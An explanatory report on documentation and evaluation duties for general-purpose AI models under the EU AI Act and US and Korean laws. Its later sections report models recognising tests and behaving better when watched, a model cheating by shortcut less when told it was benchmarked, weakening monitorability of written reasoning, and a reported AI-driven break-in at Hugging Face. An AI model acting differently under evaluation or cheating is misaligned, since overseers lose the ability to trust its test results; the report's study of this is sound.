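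A developer may supply its model only outside the EU, to a customer that then sells a product containing it in the EU. The Commission still treats the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. In that case the customer becomes the provider. A customer that overlooks such an exclusion could have to document the training of a model it knows almost nothing about.

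### Models kept in-house

Some models are released to customers late or not at all. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Article 53 applies to providers that place a model on the market, which ordinarily means supplying it to others. The Commission's guidelines also cover a model that a company uses internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to assess European borrowers would probably be covered.

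It is less clear whether the EU AI Act applies when a developer uses an unreleased model for its own research, for instance to help build the next one. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats this as an open question and sets out both sides. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but for models it mentions only placing them on the market. Developers can also rely on two exclusions, one for AI that exists solely for scientific research and development, and one for research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service.

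Pistillo reads both exclusions narrowly. On this reading, the exclusion for earlier development ends when staff start using the model in their work, and the scientific exclusion no longer applies if the legal or personnel department also uses the model. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, concedes that some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models. Staff normally use a model through software, and the combination may count as a system that the company has put into service, which would avoid the gap in the wording.

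The question of which models the duties bind became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. No downstream provider needs documents about such a model, because nobody outside the company builds on it. The record for the AI Office would matter more, because it might be the only account of the model that anyone outside the company could demand.

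### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare documentation for authorities or downstream providers, unless the model has systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, since releasing a model does not reveal what data it was trained on.

The exemption covers fewer models than the everyday use of "open source" suggests. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The developer must publish the parameters, a description of the model's architecture and information on how to use the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large companies to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger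 public safety or fundamental rights.

The developer must not charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets this broadly. A developer counts as making money from its model if it offers the model only on its own website with advertisements, or if it collects users' personal data for anything other than security. It can sell support as long as people can use the model without it.

The Act justifies the exemption on the ground that open release already provides a high level of transparency, which is only partly true. With the parameters, the software company can run its own tests on Polish CVs and keep the same version as long as it likes. It may not be able to do either with a model it rents over the internet. But the parameters do not show how the developer selected the training data or which weaknesses it found in testing. The usage information fills some of this gap, because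 the Commission expects it to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. A developer that publishes a single vague paragraph under each heading may claim the exemption, and its customers would then have no separate right to more information.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become a provider too. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this test applies only to downstream companies. When the original developer trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer must keep its documentation up to date.

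Suppose the software company fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of text about recruitment:

- Original training: 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- One-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The fine-tuning uses one five-thousandth of the threshold. Since the number of parameters is the same in the original training and the fine-tuning, the test depends only on the amount of text. The original training used 15 trillion tokens, so the software company would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold.

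Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the software company cannot find out or estimate the figure, its threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold is therefore 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, equivalent to training on about 700 billion tokens. This is stricter than the threshold that would apply if the developer disclosed the figure, but it is still far more compute than the company could use.

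A company whose changes to a model exceed the threshold has to document only those changes and the data it used for them. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently exceed it and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that made more errors after researchers fine-tuned them to sound warm. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Making a model friendlier but less reliable arguably changes none of these, and would take very little compute.

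If the product is a recruitment tool, the high-risk rules will eventually make the software company responsible for the tool's accuracy. If it is a customer-service assistant, probably nobody has to update the model documentation. The developer's documents will describe the original model, and the company that changed it will not have to produce any under the model rules. Lowering the fraction from a third to, say, a hundredth would not help, because the fine-tuning in the example would still be far below it.

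### How well compute stands in for generality and risk

Compute has advantages as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training, an authority can check it, and different people calculating it get roughly the same answer. Testing directly for generality would bring back the problem of an endless list of tasks. But the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it may take benchmarks into account later.

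Compute works tolerably well as a sign of generality when it is combined with output types. Wang and colleagues warn that a compute threshold could catch harmless climate models, but the Commission's test excludes them because they do not generate language, images or video. The test still misclassifies some models, such as the speech transcriber above the threshold and the 7-billion-parameter model below it. The exceptions can correct both kinds of error, but they create some uncertainty for small developers that lack lawyers.

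Compute is a much weaker sign of risk, partly because it leaves out what happens after training. For example, the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested scored higher on some benchmarks just by working for longer, which adds nothing to training compute. Through distillation, a small model can also gain abilities from a large one whose training the provider need not count. LexisNexis lists greater efficiency and reinforcement learning among the other developments that undermine compute thresholds. Some harmful products, such as bots that spread misinformation, also need little compute.

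Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds as a last resort, under three conditions. Rules about uses must be impractical for the problem; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the benefits must outweigh the harms. The 10²⁵ threshold seems to fit these conditions better than the 10²³ criterion, because it concerns large-scale dangers that a law might not be able to remedy afterwards. The 10²³ criterion probably fails the severity condition, since most models above it are not especially dangerous.

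But that condition seems too demanding for a documentation duty. Wrongly including a model creates some unnecessary paperwork for its developer, while wrongly leaving one out may deprive every company that builds on it of information they need. A rough and fairly low threshold is therefore reasonable for documentation. Authorities should be more cautious about inferring from compute that a model is safe.

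### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is about 140 times the training compute of the 8-billion-parameter model, which the EU criterion already includes. The fullest duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, so a developer's duties depend on its revenue as well as its models' training compute.

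New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Wang and colleagues use a version of the bill to show how lawmakers mix up different kinds of AI. That version defined AI in terms of predictions, recommendations and decisions, but its provisions on the theft of model parameters clearly concerned generative models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

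| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²³ FLOP (indicative); 10²⁵ for systemic risk | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Company size | No revenue test | Fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Main duties above $500 million in revenue |
| What developers publish | Summary of training content | Report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | Safety framework and information on new models |
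| Separate documents for downstream providers | Yes | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | In force and enforceable | In force | Signed, not yet in force |

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report for each new model stating its intended uses, languages, types of output and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, describe the role of outside evaluators, and explain in a safety framework how they assess and limit such risks. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Both states also require incident reports.

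SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a hiring tool that disadvantages thousands of applicants falls outside it. The public report might state that a model supports Polish, but the law gives the software company no right to ask how well the model reads Polish CVs. California is clearer than the EU, however, about models kept in-house. Pistillo points out that SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

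Federal law could override both state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI rules. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and as of October 2026 Congress had not passed a general override.

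South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's mixture. It sets duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending, requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI, and adds safety duties for the most advanced systems above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

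Elsewhere, duties on model developers are rare. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions they found are in binding law, and outside the EU none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

European rules may not fill the gap for customers in other countries. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument by Christoph (2026) that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to its European customers, because varying documents by market costs little. This seems right for the documents meant for downstream providers, which a developer can easily withhold from a company in Brazil or Kenya. It does not apply to the training summary, which anyone can read once the developer has published it.

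## Describing capabilities and limits when the list is incomplete

Developers covered by these rules have to describe their model's capabilities even though they can never list them all, and this is probably their hardest task. They can look up training compute and licence terms, but a description of capabilities depends on what they chose to test and how. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open-source platforms. Earlier studies had mostly found that developers knew what to write but lacked time or support. These 17 were often unsure what they could measure at all, and whether the available benchmarks captured what their models could do.

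### Intended and prohibited uses

The simplest method is for the developer to list the uses it designed and tested the model for, the uses it advises against and the uses it forbids. The software company that builds the CV tool can check this list to see whether the licence allows recruitment.

The list of restricted uses is much less informative about what the model can do. A developer may advise against using its model in hiring because the model did badly on CVs, because nobody tested it on CVs, or because the developer's lawyers were worried. A software company considering the model for hiring would look for another if this one had done badly, but it might run its own tests if nobody else had. The developer should therefore give a reason for each restriction. Banning a use also doesn't remove the capability, so a fraudster who ignores the terms of use can still exploit it.

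Many developers don't say which uses of their models are out of scope. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards, the short documents that accompany models on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. Information about use appeared under 97 different headings, which makes it hard to compare models or collect the information automatically.

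Some of the omissions may come from confusion over who is responsible. Tang and colleagues found no clear norm for whether the original developer, a company that fine-tunes the model or a later deployer should document intended and unintended uses. It would be sensible for the developer to state what it tested and what it forbids, and for each later company to add the uses it knows about.

### Benchmarks and their coverage

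A developer can start by choosing benchmarks that resemble the uses it expects. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, distinguishes multiple-choice evaluations from open-ended ones, which have many possible correct answers. Open-ended evaluations look more like real work, but evaluators usually need a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) and a person or another model to apply it.

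A benchmark's name is not enough to identify a result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 on "MATH". That figure, reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis, is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a smaller set called MATH-500. Someone who saw only "99.4% on MATH" might compare it with another model's score on different questions. Reuel, Chim and colleagues propose recording the benchmark family, any composite index, the benchmark itself, the part used and the scoring rule.

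The researchers also collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Only one organisation had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. Developers may well have the missing settings on file, but customers cannot see them. Customers should probably ignore a gap of two or three points between models that different organisations tested.

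What the tests covered matters as much as the scores. A developer could publish a table with the uses it expects as rows, languages and input types as columns, and the number of test items in each cell. The software company could then see from the empty cells where it has to do its own testing.

Developers often leave out information about bias. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 sources from after release. The developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics and non-profits covered bias more broadly and rigorously. Their work helps a company building a recruitment tool, but outsiders cannot report where the training data came from or who moderated it. In interviews,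 developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators required them, which is a fairly good argument for a legal duty to disclose.

### Ability scales

Adding more benchmarks never covers every task, so some researchers try to predict performance on tasks that nobody has tested. The main example is ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced. It measures how demanding each question is, as well as whether the model answered it correctly:

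1. The researchers wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale starts at 0, for no real demand, and has an open top level of "5+".
2. They applied the rubrics to existing benchmarks. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. With 18 ratings per question, this makes 289,944 ratings.
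3. They ran models on the questions and measured how success falls as demand rises. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.
4. They trained an "assessor", a separate statistical model that predicts from a question's ratings whether a given language model will answer it correctly.

The ratings help explain why models fail. A model that scores 60% on a science benchmark may lack scientific knowledge or may handle long questions poorly, and its results at different levels of demand can show which. The ratings also show what a benchmark measures, since a test meant to measure reasoning may mostly demand knowledge. The scale remains usable as models improve, because a level 4 question stays at level 4 even when every model can answer it.

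The software company could use the method to shortlist models. It would rate the demands of 200 typical CV tasks and compare them with each model's abilities before paying to run any of the models.

The paper reports high predictive power, including for tasks and benchmarks that the assessor had not seen. Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop ADeLe, put the accuracy at about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure needs to be compared with a baseline, because if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time.

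The 18 scales also leave out some of what a customer needs to know. A CV would probably get similar ratings in Polish and in English, although many models read English better. The ratings describe text questions, so they do not cover a tool that searches a database and works through several steps. They also do not cover propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it could do several things. For example, a model with excellent comprehension may still invent a qualification for an applicant. Ability scales therefore seem more useful for choosing what to test than as a substitute for testing.

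### Automated search for unexpected capabilities

Evaluators can also look for capabilities that nobody has thought of. Under the Code of Practice, developers of models with systemic risk must include "open-ended testing for emerging properties" in their evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

People can look for a model's unlisted capabilities and limits by hand, but software can try many more tasks. In a typical design, one language model invents a task, the model under study attempts it and a third model marks the attempt. The program discards tasks that resemble earlier ones. It uses surprising results, such as success on a task that looked too hard or failure on one that looked easy, to suggest what to try next. After several thousand rounds, the program groups the results and people read them.

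Such a search can find things that no benchmark covers, but it also has blind spots. The model that invents the tasks may have learned from much the same text as the model that attempts them, so neither may produce anything very unusual. A marking error can look like a discovery, so people have to repeat any result that matters. The share of failures is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the program is designed to look for surprises. Developers should report confirmed findings along with the number of tasks tried, and not turn the results into a score.

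### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Experts are valuable in this role because they can adapt to the model's answers. A virologist, for example, will notice that the model has left out the one step that matters and ask about it. If the team can reproduce a harmful answer, it has shown that the model can give one, but a failure to find any is harder to interpret.

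Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result is worth. Suppose an evaluator considers two possibilities equally likely: the model gives harmful answers at some rate *p*, or at half that rate. Each harmless answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2). The evaluator tries 520 prompts, the size of a well-known test set called AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers. Converted to probabilities, Kaur's results are:

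| Higher rate (*p*) | Probability of the higher rate before the test | Probability after 520 harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 49% |

Finding no harmful answers in a test is therefore strong evidence against a common harm but almost no evidence against a rare one. If a harm occurs in fewer than about 1 in 70,000 answers, even 100,000 harmless answers would not halve the odds that it exists. Kaur compared eight existing test suites with this standard and found them adequate for frequent harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

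Skilled red-teamers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts if their attacks separate safe models from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team succeeds against nine out of ten unsafe models but only one out of ten safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. A team that succeeds against nine out of ten models of both kinds learns nothing from a failure. The usual statistic, the attack success rate, does not distinguish between these teams. A developer could make it more useful by also reporting how the same team did against other models.

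Kaur's rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a new model. A developer can still use the calculation before a test to work out what claims a clean result would justify. External teams often get only a few days and limited access, so the developer should also state how much time and access they had.

### Dangerous capabilities and the Code of Practice

Red-teamers cannot rule out a rare catastrophe by waiting for harmful answers, so evaluators test for the abilities someone would need to cause one. They might check whether a model can find the mistake in a virology protocol. The Code's safety and security chapter sets out how providers of models with systemic risk should do this. In their statement with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting write that they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

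Every provider that follows the chapter must consider four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks:** the model makes such an attack easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer correct the model or shut it down.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables advanced attacks on computer systems, especially critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone persuade or deceive people strategically, for example to undermine an election.

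Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. They run light tests at set points during development, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount, and carry out a full assessment before placing the model on the market.

The full assessment must meet higher standards, with results that are accurate for the situation tested, hold in real use and are reproducible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the Code with eight developers' practices, evaluators must use state-of-the-art elicitation methods and match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will normally use the model. For example, a provider that expects attackers to fine-tune its model cannot rely on a test with a single plain prompt.

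The provider must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The institute's companion document, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), lists two exceptions: the provider has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

Providers send the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, which describes the tests, scoring and elicitation and compares the scores with those of people and other versions of the model. The report must also include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is a good rule because providers cannot pick their most flattering examples, and officials can see for themselves what a "pass" looks like.

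These tests are most informative when a model does badly. If it does worse than experts on a test that is easier than the real task, even after testers try hard to draw out its abilities, it probably cannot give much expert help with that task. A high score is more ambiguous, because a real attacker also needs materials, equipment and manual skill. The tests are of almost no use to the software company, because they don't measure whether a model rejects qualified warehouse workers.

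### What a usable result states

Whatever the method, readers need certain facts to interpret the result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and drew up 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They think that many of the criteria suit other fields too. The ones that matter most to a product builder are:

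- **Model version:** the exact version tested, and which safeguards were active.
- **Elicitation:** the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget.
- **Sample and scoring:** the number and type of questions, an example, and how people or software marked the answers.
- **Uncertainty:** a range around the score, and the number of times the evaluator ran the test.
- **Comparison with people:** who took the same test, how the evaluator recruited them and how their conditions differed from the model's.
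- **Conclusion:** what the developer infers from the result, and what evidence would change its mind.

The STREAM checklist has no separate item for what the developer did not test. Customers need this information too, because readers tend to assume that a long document covers everything. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that the standard concerns reporting, so a developer can meet it fully even when the test itself is poor.

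METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a good example of a qualitative statement in its summary of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can do AI research. METR published the summary in November but dates its observations to 23 September, and bases them on access through an interface and some information from Anthropic. It calls the model a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers, and names the test that contributed most to this view. It is "uncertain" but thinks the model is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR also discloses that the work was unpaid, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that a later assessment draws on much more internal information. These details let readers judge how much weight to give each conclusion without seeing any scores.

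### How well system cards meet the standard

Most large developers publish a system card, or model report, that describes how they tested a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the 28 criteria in STREAM. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so a report has to meet only 23. Of these, eight were fully met by at least one developer, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would disprove its conclusions.

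| Report | Best result for any one test (criteria at least partly met) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three developers published their reports before the standard existed. The assessors had helped write the standard, though they sent their judgments to the companies for comment. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average report was probably worse.

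Some of the omissions changed what readers would have concluded. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But it had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. When the test's creators ran the harder format, in which the model must find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. Their comparison was flawed on the virology test, where the experts had faced a harder format than the model. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so outsiders could not tell whether the set tested recall or planning.

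Mamirov and colleagues rated the leading developers more favorably. They had three language models search for and grade the public documentation of 50 models, for under $3 in total. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most other providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps were in deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety. The graders mainly checked whether the documentation discussed a topic in detail, whereas STREAM covers the facts a reader needs to interpret a particular test. A developer can therefore score well with these graders and badly on STREAM, which is closer to what a product builder needs.

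### From a score to a capability statement

Suppose a developer's documentation contains the line "CV assessment: 82%". The test had 500 cases, and the model got 410 right. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of cases. With 0.82 and 500, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 79% to 85%. That is better than the bare score, but the software company still cannot tell what the model did, or for whom. The developer could break the result down by language:

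| Language | Cases | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 | 258 | 86% | 82–90% |
| German | 150 | 121 | 81% | 74–87% |
| Polish | 50 | 31 | 62% | 49–75% |
| All | 500 | 410 | 82% | 79–85% |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of languages. With equal numbers of cases in each, and the same accuracy per language, it would have been about 76%. A full capability statement might read:

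> In April 2026, the developer tested the March 2026 version of the model on 500 cases, each with one typed CV and the requirements for one job. In 82% of cases (95% interval 79–85%), the model correctly judged whether the applicant met the requirements. It had one attempt per case, the published prompt, no tools and its normal safeguards. Accuracy was 86% in English, 81% in German and 62% in Polish (interval 49–75%, from only 50 cases). In 63 of its 90 errors, the model rejected a qualified applicant. Experienced recruiters working alone on 100 of the same cases were right 90% of the time (interval 84–96%). The developer searched the training data and found no copies of the cases. It did not test scanned CVs, hidden instructions in CVs, the ranking of several applicants, or the effect of an applicant's name, sex or age. The results do not apply to fine-tuned versions.

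The software company can now estimate that if 200 people apply for a warehouse job and resemble those in the test, the model will misjudge about 36 of them and wrongly reject about 25 qualified people. The company should not let the model reject anyone automatically. It also needs many more Polish cases and must test ranking itself, because its product ranks applicants and the developer tested only yes-or-no judgments.

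It should also decide what score is good enough before running those tests, because a company that has already paid for a model will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI in high-stakes fields, includes an example card that records the configuration, the scores, the flaws in the measurement and what followed. The researchers admit that they had set no minimum scores in advance, contrary to their own framework. If they had required at least 0.80 on every quality they measured, their system would have failed on two.

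### Leaked questions and selective reporting

The 79–85% interval accounts only for random variation in which cases were included in the test. Other errors can be larger, and adding more cases does not reduce them.

Suppose 100 of the 500 cases had leaked into the training data and the model got 98 of them right. It must then have got 312 of the other 400 right, which is 78%. The headline figure would be four points too high, which is more than the margin of error. A developer can search its training data for the questions and report results for the leaked and clean ones separately, but the search easily misses translations and paraphrases. Writing new questions after training is safer. Keeping the questions secret also helps, although readers then cannot inspect them. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example, which reveals little about the rest.

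Selective reporting can produce a similar error without any leak. Suppose a developer tests 20 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 82%, and reports only the best result. If chance affects each result independently, the best will be about 85% on average. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies have tested several variants to do well on particular benchmarks, and have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. They also warn about developers that publish dangerous-capability results only for a model with its safeguards on, because the model may look much less safe once someone bypasses them. The remedy is to state how many variants and benchmarks the developer tried, and ideally to choose the benchmarks before seeing any results.

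### Under-elicitation

Poor elicitation or a model's refusal to answer can hide an ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing dangerous capabilities at the upper limit of what a model can do. Evaluators should therefore try hard to elicit these capabilities and report their best result.

That result would mislead the software company, which will use one prompt and one attempt. When an ordinary set-up and the strongest one the developer tried give very different scores, the developer should publish both. If the CV score rose from 82% to 91% with a better prompt and a second check by the model, the company would learn that the extra work was worthwhile, and an authority would learn that the model could score higher than 82%.

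### Models that recognise a test

Even thorough elicitation is reliable only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model might then hide an ability, or behave better than it would with real users.

Anthropic measures in its own audits how often recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. An investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum contributor cheema objects that the system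 card offers little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows that test recognition affected 43% of transcripts, but not whether the model behaved better or worse in them, cannot correct the results.

Developers can measure, at least crudely, how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a test that tempted it to cheat by taking a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Telling a model about a test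 is also different from letting it infer this. But the design is simple, and developers could run the same comparison on many tests and publish both rates.

More test questions would not solve the problem. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, all its answers depend on that strategy. If the strategy is to behave well, 10,000 good results are no better than 100 as evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

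Evaluators can sometimes tell that a model has recognised a test by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this may become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. If a model's written reasoning reveals less of what determines its behaviour, reasoning that does not mention a test is weaker evidence that the model did not recognise one.

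Developers should therefore state how often the model appeared to recognise its tests, how they checked, and how the results changed when they made the tests more realistic. The problem is probably smaller for a routine skill like reading CVs than for cheating or dangerous knowledge, because the model has less reason to behave differently in a test. The software company can also check part of this itself by having recruiters review a random sample of the tool's decisions on real applications.

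## Writing the documentation and deciding who sees it

A developer that has tested its model still has to decide what to write down and who may read it. The usual formats are older than today's general-purpose models. In 2018, researchers proposed the model card, a short document on what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it works badly. The same year, others proposed the datasheet, which gives similar information about a dataset, such as who collected it and how. Model cards in particular became popular, and Hugging Face now encourages everyone who uploads a model to write one.

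Tang and colleagues identify three assumptions behind these formats: the model did one bounded task with testable outputs, few people changed it after release, and the organisation that wrote the card also owned the model. The bank's default predictor fits all three, but a general-purpose model does not. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely to produce toxic content than the models they came from. The original model's card would badly mislead anyone using one of these fine-tuned models.

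Model cards are also mostly voluntary, so developers can leave out whatever is difficult or unflattering. Tang and colleagues interviewed one developer who had tested a model for bias because the benchmark was easy to add to the code, but had not tested for hallucinations because other companies rarely reported them. Another asked why anyone would want to share their model's weaknesses. A law that lists what model cards must contain could correct this, provided the list includes weaknesses.

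### The two annexes

In the AI Act, *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation for authorities, and *Annex XII* (European Commission) does the same for the documents that downstream providers receive.

Both annexes cover the model's intended tasks, the systems it can go into, its acceptable use policy, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters, inputs, outputs and licence. They also cover the type and origin of the data and how the developer cleaned and filtered it.

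Annex XI adds the amount of data, methods for detecting unsuitable sources and biases, training compute, training time, energy use, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. Annex XII adds practical matters, such as software versions and the maximum length of an input. Unlike the Annex XII list, the Annex XI list applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small developer can presumably write less.

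### The Model Documentation Form

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), published in July 2025, combines the two lists in one form. Oliver and Bommasani chaired the work on its transparency chapter, which has three measures: write the documentation, provide it to those entitled to it, and protect its quality. Developers that sign the Code may fill in the form or record the same information in another way.

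Each item on the *Model Documentation Form* has three boxes, which show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. When the AI Office requests items for itself or for national authorities, it must state its legal basis and purpose and ask only for what is strictly necessary.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
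|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | No |
| Training time | Days, and days of chip use | Range | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
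| Type, origin and curation of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Means of integration, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Test results and known limits | No field | No field | No field |

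For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the AI Office could obtain the parameter count (8.0 × 10⁹), the token count (1.5 × 10¹³) and the compute (7.2 × 10²³ FLOP). The software company would learn only that the model has between 5 and 15 billion parameters. Annex XII requires the "number of parameters", and it is debatable whether a range satisfies that.

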